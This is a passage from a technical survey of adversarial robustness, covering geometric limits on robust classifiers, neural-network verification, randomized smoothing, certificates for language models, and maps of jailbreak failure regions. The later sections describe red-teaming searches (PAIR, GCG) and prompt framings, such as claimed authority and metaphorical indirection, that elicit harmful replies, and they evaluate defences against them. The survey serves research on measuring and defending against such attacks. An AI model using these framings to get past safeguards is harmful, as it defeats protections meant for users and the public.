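Geometry can limit robustness even without a low limit on the data's density, so Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) did not assume one in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They asked how robust a classifier could be if it must misclassify a given share of inputs. The answer depends on which error set of that size grows least when enlarged by ε. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. For attacks limited by straight-line distance, they built the error set from balls. They proved that the resulting estimate approaches the true limit as the numbers of shapes and images grow together in the right proportion.

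On CIFAR-10, they found a set that held 5.9% of test images and grew to 18.1% when they enlarged it by 8/255 per value. A search of this kind can miss better sets. Apart from sampling error, the figure can therefore only overstate the share of images that geometry forces to be vulnerable. They also looked for sets with error rates close to those of robustly trained networks of the time:

| Images and attack limit | Trained network: errors before and under attack | Set found: share of images before and after enlargement |
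|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per value | 1.20%, 10.70% | 1.35%, 8.28% |
| MNIST, straight-line distance 1.5 | 1.00%, 20.00% | 1.08%, 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 12.70%, 52.96% | 14.22%, 29.21% |

The digit network in the first row was close to the estimated limit. In the other two rows, geometry accounts for only part of the vulnerability. The networks date from 2018 and 2019, so the size of the gap is out of date.

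Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes and balls with half-spaces, after extending the Gaussian inequality to further distance measures and to distributions that vary more in some directions than in others. For standard Gaussian data with a limit on how much each value can change, they showed that the slowest-growing set depends on a single coordinate, like the one-pixel classifier above. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, half-spaces raised the estimated best possible robustness from about 82% to above 93%. By this estimate, geometry would make at most 7% of images unavoidably vulnerable, down from about 18%.

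Both groups warn that they found sets of errors, not classifiers that make those errors. A classifier that errs on exactly such a set might be very hard, or impossible, to learn.

### Are the classes far apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for separation directly by measuring the distance between images of different classes. They defined distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

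| Images | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

These figures exclude a few images that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels, including three of the 73,257 SVHN images. Every distance in the table is at least three times the usual attack limit.

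They also proved that if the classes as a whole are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. Moving a member of a class by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so its label stays correct.

Distances between sampled images are weak evidence that whole classes are separated, though. Suppose the images were noise, with 3,072 independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two classes were images averaging above 0.5 and images averaging below it. In a sample of 50,000, the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in some value. Yet the averages typically lie only about 0.005 from 0.5, so changing each value by 0.031 would move virtually every image into the other class.

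Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the full distributions, but they infer from the absence of close pairs that such pairs are rare. That inference fails in the noise example, where nearly every image has a close neighbour in the other class but no sample of realistic size would reveal it. Human vision is better evidence for separation. People still recognise a frog after every pixel value has been changed by 8/255, so changes of that size rarely turn an image of one real class into an image of another. Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid the sampling problem by comparing each image with a fixed region instead of with other images.

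### Higher resolution still makes networks easier to fool

Even if geometry permits robust classifiers for images, trained networks may not approach them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on their three collections, using four network designs, four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and either no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising. They then compared the most robust network at each resolution. From 64 to 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated pictures.

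The loss of robustness at higher resolution could come from the data's geometry or the networks' design. The averaging argument for enlarged digits suggests that the networks are at least partly responsible. A classifier for 256-pixel images could average them down to 64 pixels and use the best 64-pixel network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this classifier would be as accurate as the 64-pixel network and, by that measure, at least as robust. The best achievable robustness at that accuracy therefore can't fall as resolution rises. The trained networks may have lost robustness because they relied on fine detail, and doing so usually improved their accuracy on unaltered images.

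### Does geometry force errors to exist?

Shafahi and colleagues count a change of label as adversarial even if the new label is right. Under this definition, if two classes meet at the equator of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point has an adversarial example, even if the classifier never errs and so has an empty adversarial region. The Gaussian inequality concerns actual errors, but it applies only if the set of errors already has positive measure. Neither result shows that a classifier must make errors, so geometry doesn't rule out full coverage.

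The cube theorem also applies to the true labels, since they divide the cube into regions. If it guarantees that most frog images are within ε of an image the classifier labels differently, then most are also within ε of an image that truly isn't a frog. The theorem therefore can't give a strong guarantee for changes too small to alter what a picture shows. When data are spread out, geometry explains why an attacker can get from almost any input to a rare error with a small change, but the measurements indicate that it explains only part of the vulnerability for photographs.

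The rest may come from the difficulty of learning a robust classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks for any size of training set. Each task has a perfectly robust classifier, and an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but every learning method averages less than 51% accuracy under attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes tasks in which enough data would identify a robust classifier in principle, but no algorithm in the broad class of statistical-query algorithms can find it efficiently. It also states that concentration of measure is probably not enough to explain adversarial examples in practice.

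Other recent proofs cover only particular kinds of network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), for example, applies the geometric tools to image networks with random weights. Nobody has shown that classifying photographs is one of the tasks where robust learning is impossible. A finite defence that achieves local coverage on nearly all photographs may therefore exist, even though current training methods haven't produced one.

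## Certificates and verification: where a finite check does cover a region

A proof can rule out failures altogether, while a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. On small input spaces, finitely many checks can show that the adversarial region is empty. For larger models, they can show that no failure lies within a stated distance of a given input.

### Covering a bounded space with test points

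Suppose the inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1 and the harm score has Lipschitz constant L. If a test point scores at least m below the threshold, no input within m/L of it can fail. When every input lies within m/L of one of finitely many such points, the tests show that the model has no adversarial region, even though the cube contains infinitely many inputs.

If m = 0.1, L = 5, and distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, each test covers every point within 0.02 of the tested input. The interval from 0 to 1 then needs 25 tests, the unit square needs 25², or 625, and the ten-dimensional unit cube needs 25¹⁰, or about 10¹⁴.

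*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) proves the corresponding result for networks: searching an evenly spaced grid finds the lowest value of a function to within an error that depends on the spacing and the Lipschitz constant. An even grid uses more tests than necessary, because a test where the score is very low clears a much larger area. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) therefore chooses its tests one at a time. The results so far and the Lipschitz constant give a limit on the function between the test points. This limit has a sawtooth shape, and the next test goes at the tip of the worst tooth.

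If retraining halves the example curve to 3.375 · x² · (1 − x), its maximum value is 0.5 and L = 3.375. With the threshold still at 0.625, an even grid spaced for the smallest margin needs 14 tests, while seven well-placed tests are enough. Savings like this help when there are few dimensions, but they don't generally stop the number of tests from growing exponentially with the number of dimensions.

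The argument also needs a valid value for L that is not much too large. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that computing the smallest valid value is NP-hard, so no algorithm is fast on every network unless a widely held conjecture is false. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes this value exactly for networks built from linear pieces. If stopped early, it still returns an upper bound, which is enough for the covering argument.

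### The finite list of prompts

Checking every prompt up to a fixed length doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, because there are only finitely many of them. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁴ prompts of three tokens, 10⁴⁷ of ten and 10⁴⁷⁰ of a hundred. Given a program that scores each reply, one can in principle decide whether any prompt of up to a hundred tokens fails by testing them all. But at a billion prompts a second, testing the ten-token prompts alone would take more than 10³⁰ years.

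Verification is manageable when the region is a short list of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism inside GPT-2 with a small symbolic program and proves several properties of the altered model for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The proofs do not apply to the original GPT-2.

### Exact checks of a fixed network

Verifiers avoid listing inputs by using the network's structure. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any given pattern of which units pass numbers on, the whole network is a linear function, and the inputs that produce the pattern are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming can then determine whether any of those inputs gets a wrong answer. A network with k units has at most 2^k patterns, so a program that checks them all always stops with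 the right answer, even though the region contains infinitely many inputs.

Working through every pattern is usually hopeless, since 300 units allow about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers first try to bound many patterns at once. Consider the score

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1, with τ = 0.625.

The first term is between 0 and 1 and the second is between 0 and 0.5, so the score is at most 1. That bound isn't low enough, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases based on the second unit. If the unit outputs zero, x is at most 0.5 and the score equals x. If the unit passes its input on, the score is x − (x − 0.5), which equals 0.5. The score is at most 0.5 in both cases, so no input fails.

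This method is called branch and bound. A verifier that keeps splitting until it has an answer is exact. One that stops after the first bound is much faster and still sound, but it may fail to certify a safe network.

### Why a robust network is harder to build than to attack

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier gives a different label to some input within distance ε of a given one. Anyone can check a proposed adversarial example quickly by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, because ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not x" is 1 − x, and "x or y" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). A fast attack that worked on every network could therefore find values that make any given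 formula true, whenever such values exist, and no known algorithm does this quickly for all formulas. The complementary problem, proving that no adversarial example exists, is coNP-complete.

These results concern the worst case. An annual competition for verifiers includes 100 random formulas, with up to 100 variables, written as ReLU networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four programs solved all 100.

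An attacker needs to find one input that changes the label, while a developer building a robust network needs to find parameters under which every nearby input keeps it. Marro and Lombardi show that this second problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, even when the network has to be robust around only a single input. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, a developer couldn't always solve it efficiently even with a machine that solved NP problems instantly.

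The paper suggests that this asymmetry explains why attackers keep breaking new defences. It may contribute, but the theorem is weak evidence for that. The proof uses networks designed to encode formulas, while developers can choose an easier design. The proof also restricts which parameters count as valid. Without that restriction, a developer could set every weight to zero and get a perfectly robust but useless classifier.

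A defence can also reverse the asymmetry by checking inputs as they arrive. Marro and Lombardi propose running an exact attack on each input and flagging it if the attack finds a point with a different label within ε. If an attacker changes the label by moving x to x′, less than ε away, the check flags x′ because x is a differently labelled point within ε of it. No attack within ε can therefore get past this defence, and finding a larger one that does is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

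The exact check requires an NP-hard computation for every input, and it raises false alarms for ordinary inputs near a border between classes. On small networks, a pool of seven faster, inexact attacks overestimated the distance to the border by only 2% to 5% on average, but an inexact attack can still miss an adversarial example.

### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large to verify exactly, developers can build a new classifier around the old one and prove something about that. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the best possible guarantee for the following procedure:

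1. Make many copies of the input x and add Gaussian noise of strength σ to every value in each copy.
2. Run the original classifier on the copies and return the most common label.
3. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within a straight-line distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value across its full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 values by about 8 levels each.

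To see where the formula comes from, suppose the attacker moves x by a distance d, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The move does most harm if the original classifier gives other labels to everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to it. In that case the label's probability falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which reaches one half when d = σΦ⁻¹(p). For any other arrangement of the labels, the probability falls by no more than this. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone can't justify a larger radius.

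Half-spaces are the extreme case both here and in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and the two results give the same number. If the original classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within 1.16 of one of its errors, and the smoothed classifier makes no error within 1.16 of the clean image. The original classifier still makes the nearby errors, but they are too few to change the vote.

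Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so it must be estimated from samples. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, one can state that p is at least 0.99 with less than a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Each certificate carries this risk. The sample size also limits the radius. At the same level of confidence, 100,000 unanimous copies support a radius of only about 1.9 when σ is 0.5.

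Stronger noise allows larger radii but destroys detail. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of 2019 were 67% accurate with σ = 0.25 and 44% accurate with σ = 1. Later versions use an image-generating model to clean up the noisy copies before classifying them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports record certified accuracies from improving this approach.

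### What developers can certify in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within the radius alters the label. Smoothing can raise it, and so can designing a network with a small Lipschitz constant. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a constant of at most 1, compared with a bound of about 790,000 for AlexNet. The certified radius is then the margin divided by the constant, and computing it requires no sampling.

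| Images and attack limit | Method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per value | Branch and bound | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | Branch and bound | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 36/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 108/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 55.8% |
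| ImageNet, straight-line distance 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, straight-line distance 1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, straight-line distance 1 | Smoothing, 2019 | 57% | 37% |

The branch-and-bound figures come from Ladner and colleagues. Certificates without sampling now exist for networks with billions of parameters, but at a distance of 1 on ImageNet they cover fewer images than smoothing did in 2019. In every row, a large share of the images that the model classifies correctly has no certificate or only a smaller one.

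Some certificates are missing because the verifier ran out of time. It ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each image and left 2,994 of 60,000 checks unfinished. For the CIFAR-10 network in the first row, 6.6% of checks timed out. A wider version had a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%, but 14.3% of its checks timed out, so it may be the more robust of the two.

The competition's other tasks show how much depends on the kind of region and network:

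| Task | Size of network | Region checked | Result of the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 300 units | Ranges of five flight measurements | All 186 problems solved: 139 proofs, 47 counterexamples |
| Safety conditions for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | Every state within fixed limits, in two to six dimensions | All 12 solved: 6 proofs, 6 counterexamples |
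| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | Changes to between one and all 150,528 values of a photograph | All 18 proved |
| Traffic signs, with weights of only +1 or −1 in most layers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Small changes to every value of an image | No proofs, 36 counterexamples, 9 unsolved |

The six proofs for control systems each cover the system's whole input space. The original checks on the aircraft problems took up to several days, and some never finished. Three verifiers now solve each of these problems in about two minutes or less. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but each of its proofs covers only changes to one photograph.

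Verifiers also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, one program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another gave 58. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. Even a correct program may assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step, so an input very close to the threshold can give different results on different machines. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that other software can check, which would make each "safe" verdict a certificate in the strict sense.

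### Certificates for language models

Exact methods have reached small language models, but only at very small radii. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that the 124-million-parameter GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 prompts. An earlier setting had certified 54%, but at smaller radii an attack changed the token for two of the certified prompts. The researchers then increased a safety factor from 1.5 to 2, and the attack found no more false certificates in 150 checks. These checks support the method but don't prove it sound. Because tokens are discrete, a region this small may not contain any other prompt.

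Counting changed tokens is a more natural measure of distance for text. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) create many shortened versions of a prompt by deleting random tokens from the user's part, then take a majority vote over the model's responses. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each version keeps ten, and an attacker changes three. About 73% of the versions contain none of the changed tokens, so the attacker can affect at most 27% of the votes. If more than 77% of the versions of the original prompt led to a refusal, the majority still refuses. On Meta's Llama-3, they report that the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while usefulness on harmless requests was 94.1%.

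Their certificate covers prompts that differ from a known prompt in a limited number of tokens. A jailbreaker can write an entirely new one.

Another defence, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the responses. Its original certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because attack success declines gradually as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that the jailbreak fails with at least a certain probability, which it estimates from two known kinds of attack. The new guarantee is more realistic, but it may not hold for an attack that tolerates changes better than those two kinds.

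Most other certificates for language models concern coverage in measure. *Lumos* (2025) draws prompts at random from a chosen distribution and bounds the probability of a safe response at a confidence level such as 95%. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the average error of a model that judges whether replies are safe. The bound holds only if the judged model and the distribution of prompts stay the same after certification. That distribution can include known attacks, but a new attack changes it.

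Two methods certify limits on the probability of a bad response to a single prompt, and both have to be rerun for each new prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) explores the tree of possible responses, starting with the most probable branches. If responses with a total probability of 90% satisfy a rule, 2% break it and 8% remain unexplored, the model satisfies the rule with a probability between 90% and 98%. These limits involve no sampling error and get tighter with every step. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) deals with harmful responses so rare that ordinary sampling never produces one, which leaves the lower limit on their probability at zero. It steers the model towards harmful responses and corrects for the steering, which gives a valid lower limit above zero.

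### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for one region gives no protection outside it, and the regions can be tiny in practice. One of the competition's tasks is to check whether a classifier still recognises an object after a robot's camera has moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

These certificates also show only that the label stays constant, and the label may be wrong. Adversarial regions have volume, so an input well inside one can be surrounded by inputs with the same wrong label and receive a valid certificate for that label. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only test images whose correct label is known, but the correct label of a new input in use is unknown.

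Distance is also a poor guide to meaning. Changing a single word can turn a request for help poisoning someone into one for help treating them, and a certificate that allows three changed tokens would guarantee a refusal in both cases. A paraphrase can also keep the meaning while changing every word, which puts it far outside the radius. Ladner and colleagues describe a task that tries to deal with this. Its designers turned sentences into lists of 30 numbers, generated rewordings of each sentence, and drew the smallest box around each group. The best verifiers proved a small classifier was right throughout 418 of the boxes and found errors in the other 662. But a box can leave out rewordings that nobody generated and include points that don't correspond to any sentence.

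A proof is also only as good as the property it establishes. Proofs for control systems rely on equations for how the system moves, and a real machine may move differently. Harmful text has no such equations, so a certificate for a language model has to use a fixed rule or another model's judgement. Any harmful reply that the rule or model accepts counts as safe in the proof.

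## Maps of failure regions in language models

Certificates for language models cover small neighbourhoods around known prompts. Munshi and colleagues instead surveyed a wide range of prompt styles to map where a model's failures lie and how far they extend. Bhatt and colleagues later used these maps to support a theorem about defences, and the strength of that support depends on what the maps measure.

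### How the maps are made

GPT-5-Mini scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on two axes, query indirection and authority framing. Query indirection runs from a plain request to a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one. Authority framing runs from no claim of authority to the persona of an administrator or expert. The researchers divide the resulting square into a 25 by 25 grid of 625 cells.

The search can make up to 15,000 queries to the model under test and is designed to find varied attacks instead of a single best one. For each cell, it keeps the prompt with the highest harm score so far. Two other models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge each reply for ten kinds of harm, such as violence, fraud and malware, and the harm score is the highest of the ten results. A cell fails if its prompt scores above 0.5.

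A failing cell therefore contains at least one prompt that produced a reply the judges rated as harmful. Every other prompt in the cell might get a safe reply. The map shows which styles of prompt can cause a failure, but not how often they do.

### Three models, three maps

Llama-3-8B comes from Meta, and the other two models come from OpenAI.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
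| Filled cells, out of 625 | 394 | 227 | 452 |
| Failing cells | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Failing cells as a share of filled cells | 93.9% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Failing cells as a share of all cells | 59.2% | 23.4% | 0% |
| Mean score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Munshi and colleagues describe nearly the whole explored map of Llama-3-8B as one massive basin. On the map of GPT-OSS-20B, failing cells cluster where requests are fairly direct and authority is low to moderate, and also along the edge where authority is at its maximum. Safe cells are scattered between them. On all three maps, the score changes abruptly at certain levels of authority framing.

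Counts like these can vary a lot from run to run. The researchers mapped five more models three times each, with a smaller budget of 3,000 queries. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 128 failing cells, with a standard deviation of 84. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 95, with a standard deviation of less than 2.

### Moving the threshold

GPT-5-Mini has no basin at a threshold of 0.5 because its highest score is exactly 0.50. But its mean is 0.47, so most of its scores must lie just below that maximum. The 452 scores add up to 213.2, which is 12.8 less than if every cell had scored 0.50. Each cell at or below 0.30 accounts for at least 0.20 of that shortfall, so there can be at most 64 of them. At a threshold of 0.30, at least 388 of the 452 cells (86%) would fail, and the map would look much more like Llama-3-8B's.

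Bhatt and colleagues ran a small new search on GPT-5-Mini with a threshold of 0.30 and GPT-4.1 as the only judge. The search filled 14 cells, 7 of which scored above 0.30. Fourteen cells are too few to estimate the share of cells that fail, but the model has a failing region at 0.30 and none at the other threshold.

A score of 0.47 may not indicate any harm. The experiment's settings give equal weight to the judges' votes and their probabilities. If the score is the average of the two, a reply that neither judge votes unsafe can't score above 0.5. The judges also report their confidence. If that number measures confidence in the verdict, whether safe or unsafe, a reply that both judges are certain is safe would score 0.5. GPT-5-Mini's plateau could then consist of ordinary refusals, which a threshold of 0.30 would count as failures. Checking this would require reading the replies. Munshi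 and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' biases call for human validation.

The effect of the threshold is easier to see with a simpler score. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) had a small story-writing model continue the same harmless opening about a million times and scored the stories for toxicity. The rate of toxic stories was 4.4 in 100,000 at the strictest of four thresholds and 29 in 100,000 at the loosest. Lowering the threshold multiplied the number of failures by more than six, even though the stories were the same.

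Changing the judge can matter just as much. When Munshi and colleagues repeated their search with a standard toxicity score, the number of failing cells fell from 370 to 288 for Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 for GPT-OSS-20B. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy can drop almost to chance on replies to adversarial prompts, and that choosing a different threshold doesn't fix this.

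### Before and after three defences

Munshi and colleagues then mapped Llama-3-8B again behind each of three defences. The first was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The second paraphrased each prompt, and the third, a "constitutional" rewriter, revised prompts according to written principles. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages for the defended model, so they may be off by one or so.

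| Defence | Filled cells | Failing cells | Share of filled cells that fail | Original 370 failing cells that still fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 370 |
| Perplexity filter | 329 | 310 | 94.2% | 283 |
| Paraphrase | 318 | 283 | 89.0% | 259 |
| Constitutional rewriter | 117 | 107 | 91.5% | 101 |

The number of failing cells fell by 16%, 24% and 71%, but the share of filled cells that fail hardly changed. The researchers present the steady share as evidence that basins survive such defences, in line with a mathematical bound they derive. However, the share can stay high even if most of the failures are gone, because a failing cell that a defence leaves empty drops out of both the numerator and the denominator.

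With the rewriter, 269 of the original 370 failing cells no longer appear as failures. The new map has about 10 filled cells that don't fail, so at most 10 of the 269 were tested and scored below the threshold. The other 259 or more are empty, meaning they have no measurement after the defence. By the same arithmetic, at least 68 of the 87 cells lost with the perplexity filter are empty, as are at least 76 of the 111 lost with paraphrasing.

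A cell may be empty because the defence blocked every harmful prompt of that style. It may also be empty because rewriting moved prompts to other parts of the map, or because the search had fewer good prompts to build on and never reached that cell. The settings list an "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05. If this means that a cell counts as empty when its best score is below 0.05, the cells where a defence worked best would look like cells the search never reached.

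The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the defences made the missing cells safe. Sending the prompts from the original 370 failing cells through each defence and scoring the replies would show how many of those attacks it stops. A new search would still be needed to find out whether an attacker could replace the stopped attacks with others that work.

### Do neighbouring cells form a basin?

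Whether failing cells form a basin depends on which prompts count as close. The map's two coordinates determine this, and they describe how a request is framed but not what it asks for. A request for a poem and a request for malware can have the same coordinates, even though only the malware request leads to a harmful reply. The harm score is therefore not a function of the coordinates, let alone a continuous one. The map has a single value in each cell only because the search keeps the highest score found there.

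Two neighbouring failing cells may contain prompts about unrelated kinds of harm, with no series of small rewordings that turns one prompt into the other while every prompt along the way still fails. If the axes were prompt length and subject, the same prompts would still fail, but the number and shapes of the basins could be completely different.

The scores can also change sharply between cells. Bhatt and colleagues filled 82 cells in their map of GPT-3.5 Turbo and found a maximum slope of 23.63 between two of them. Neighbouring cells are about 0.04 apart, so the scores of two adjacent cells must differ by about 0.95, almost the entire range. A continuous surface can pass through any finite set of scores, so a smooth-looking plot isn't evidence that the model's behaviour is smooth.

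Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested closeness in meaning instead. They had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make the attacks more effective, and estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each version. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original to 28% for the most harmful rewording. This is compatible with a continuous harm score, since the score would change by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a developer who had tested only the original wording would have had no warning about the rewording.

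### When a search finds nothing

Munshi and colleagues gave four other search methods the same budget of 15,000 queries per model. On GPT-OSS-20B, a method called PAIR filled 395 cells and found 73 that failed, half as many as the variety-seeking search found in 227 cells. GCG, an attack guided by the model's internal gradients, filled 217 cells and never scored above 0.50. Anyone who had used only GCG would have concluded that GPT-OSS-20B has no basins, just as the published map suggests for GPT-5-Mini. (The GCG figures need some caution. For Llama-3-8B, the paper lists 173 failing cells but a coverage of 7.2%, which is only 45 cells.)

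GPT-5-Mini held up against every method tried on it, which is better evidence of robustness than one failed search. But the methods all relied on the same judges and used single messages instead of longer conversations. Even if the 15,000 prompts had been independent random draws from one distribution, finding no failures would only make a failure rate above 1 in 5,000 unlikely.

Independent experiments confirm that searches can miss failures that are known to exist. Parulekar and Liu (2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*) studied small models in which between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs produce a particular output. Methods that search for such inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Liu and colleagues saw the same with a harmful request about illegal goods. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply in 0.25% of 10,000 samples,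 but one established method for estimating rare events returned zero in all five runs of 1,024 samples each.

### How often rare failures happen

A language model usually picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one occasion and a harmful reply on another. Let q(x) be the probability of a harmful reply to prompt x. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish three measures of the resulting risk. The worst-query risk is the highest value of q among n prompts. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts for which q(x) is above a threshold, which is the measure of the adversarial region with q as the harm score. The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n prompts gets a harmful reply:

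1 − (1 − q(x₁)) · (1 − q(x₂)) · … · (1 − q(xₙ)).

Suppose that q, the probability of a harmful reply, is one in 100,000 for every prompt. No prompt exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the adversarial region is empty and the behaviour frequency is zero. But after a million prompts, the probability of at least one harmful reply is above 99.99%. Covering every prompt whose q exceeds the threshold therefore doesn't prevent regular failures in a widely used system.

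The maps don't distinguish prompts that fail regularly from those that fail only occasionally. The models' replies were partly random and the search kept the highest score, so a prompt that fails once in a hundred attempts can make its cell count as a failure if the judges score that attempt.

Angell and colleagues measured how much repeated sampling matters by sending 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to five models trained to refuse them. The first column below shows how many requests got a harmful reply when the model always chose its most probable next token. The second shows how many got at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random samples.

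| Model | Single most-probable-token reply | At least one of 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The same judge flagged far fewer requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate can't be that high on every model's replies, but the rate could differ between models.

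Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. If a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original and 1 in 10 in the altered model, its weight is 1/1,000. A thousand samples would contain about 100 such replies, and 100 × 1/1,000 ÷ 1,000 recovers the original probability of 1 in 10,000. Their method matches the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

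Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust the model's weights instead and estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. They checked the method on events whose probability they could establish independently. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over the events. But the altered model has to produce every important kind of failure reasonably often. If it concentrates on a few that are easy to find, the estimate can be far too low. They also point out that finding a prompt that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

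All these estimates are for given prompts, but developers need to know about prompts that users haven't sent yet. Jones and colleagues estimate q for a sample of prompts, fit a straight line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

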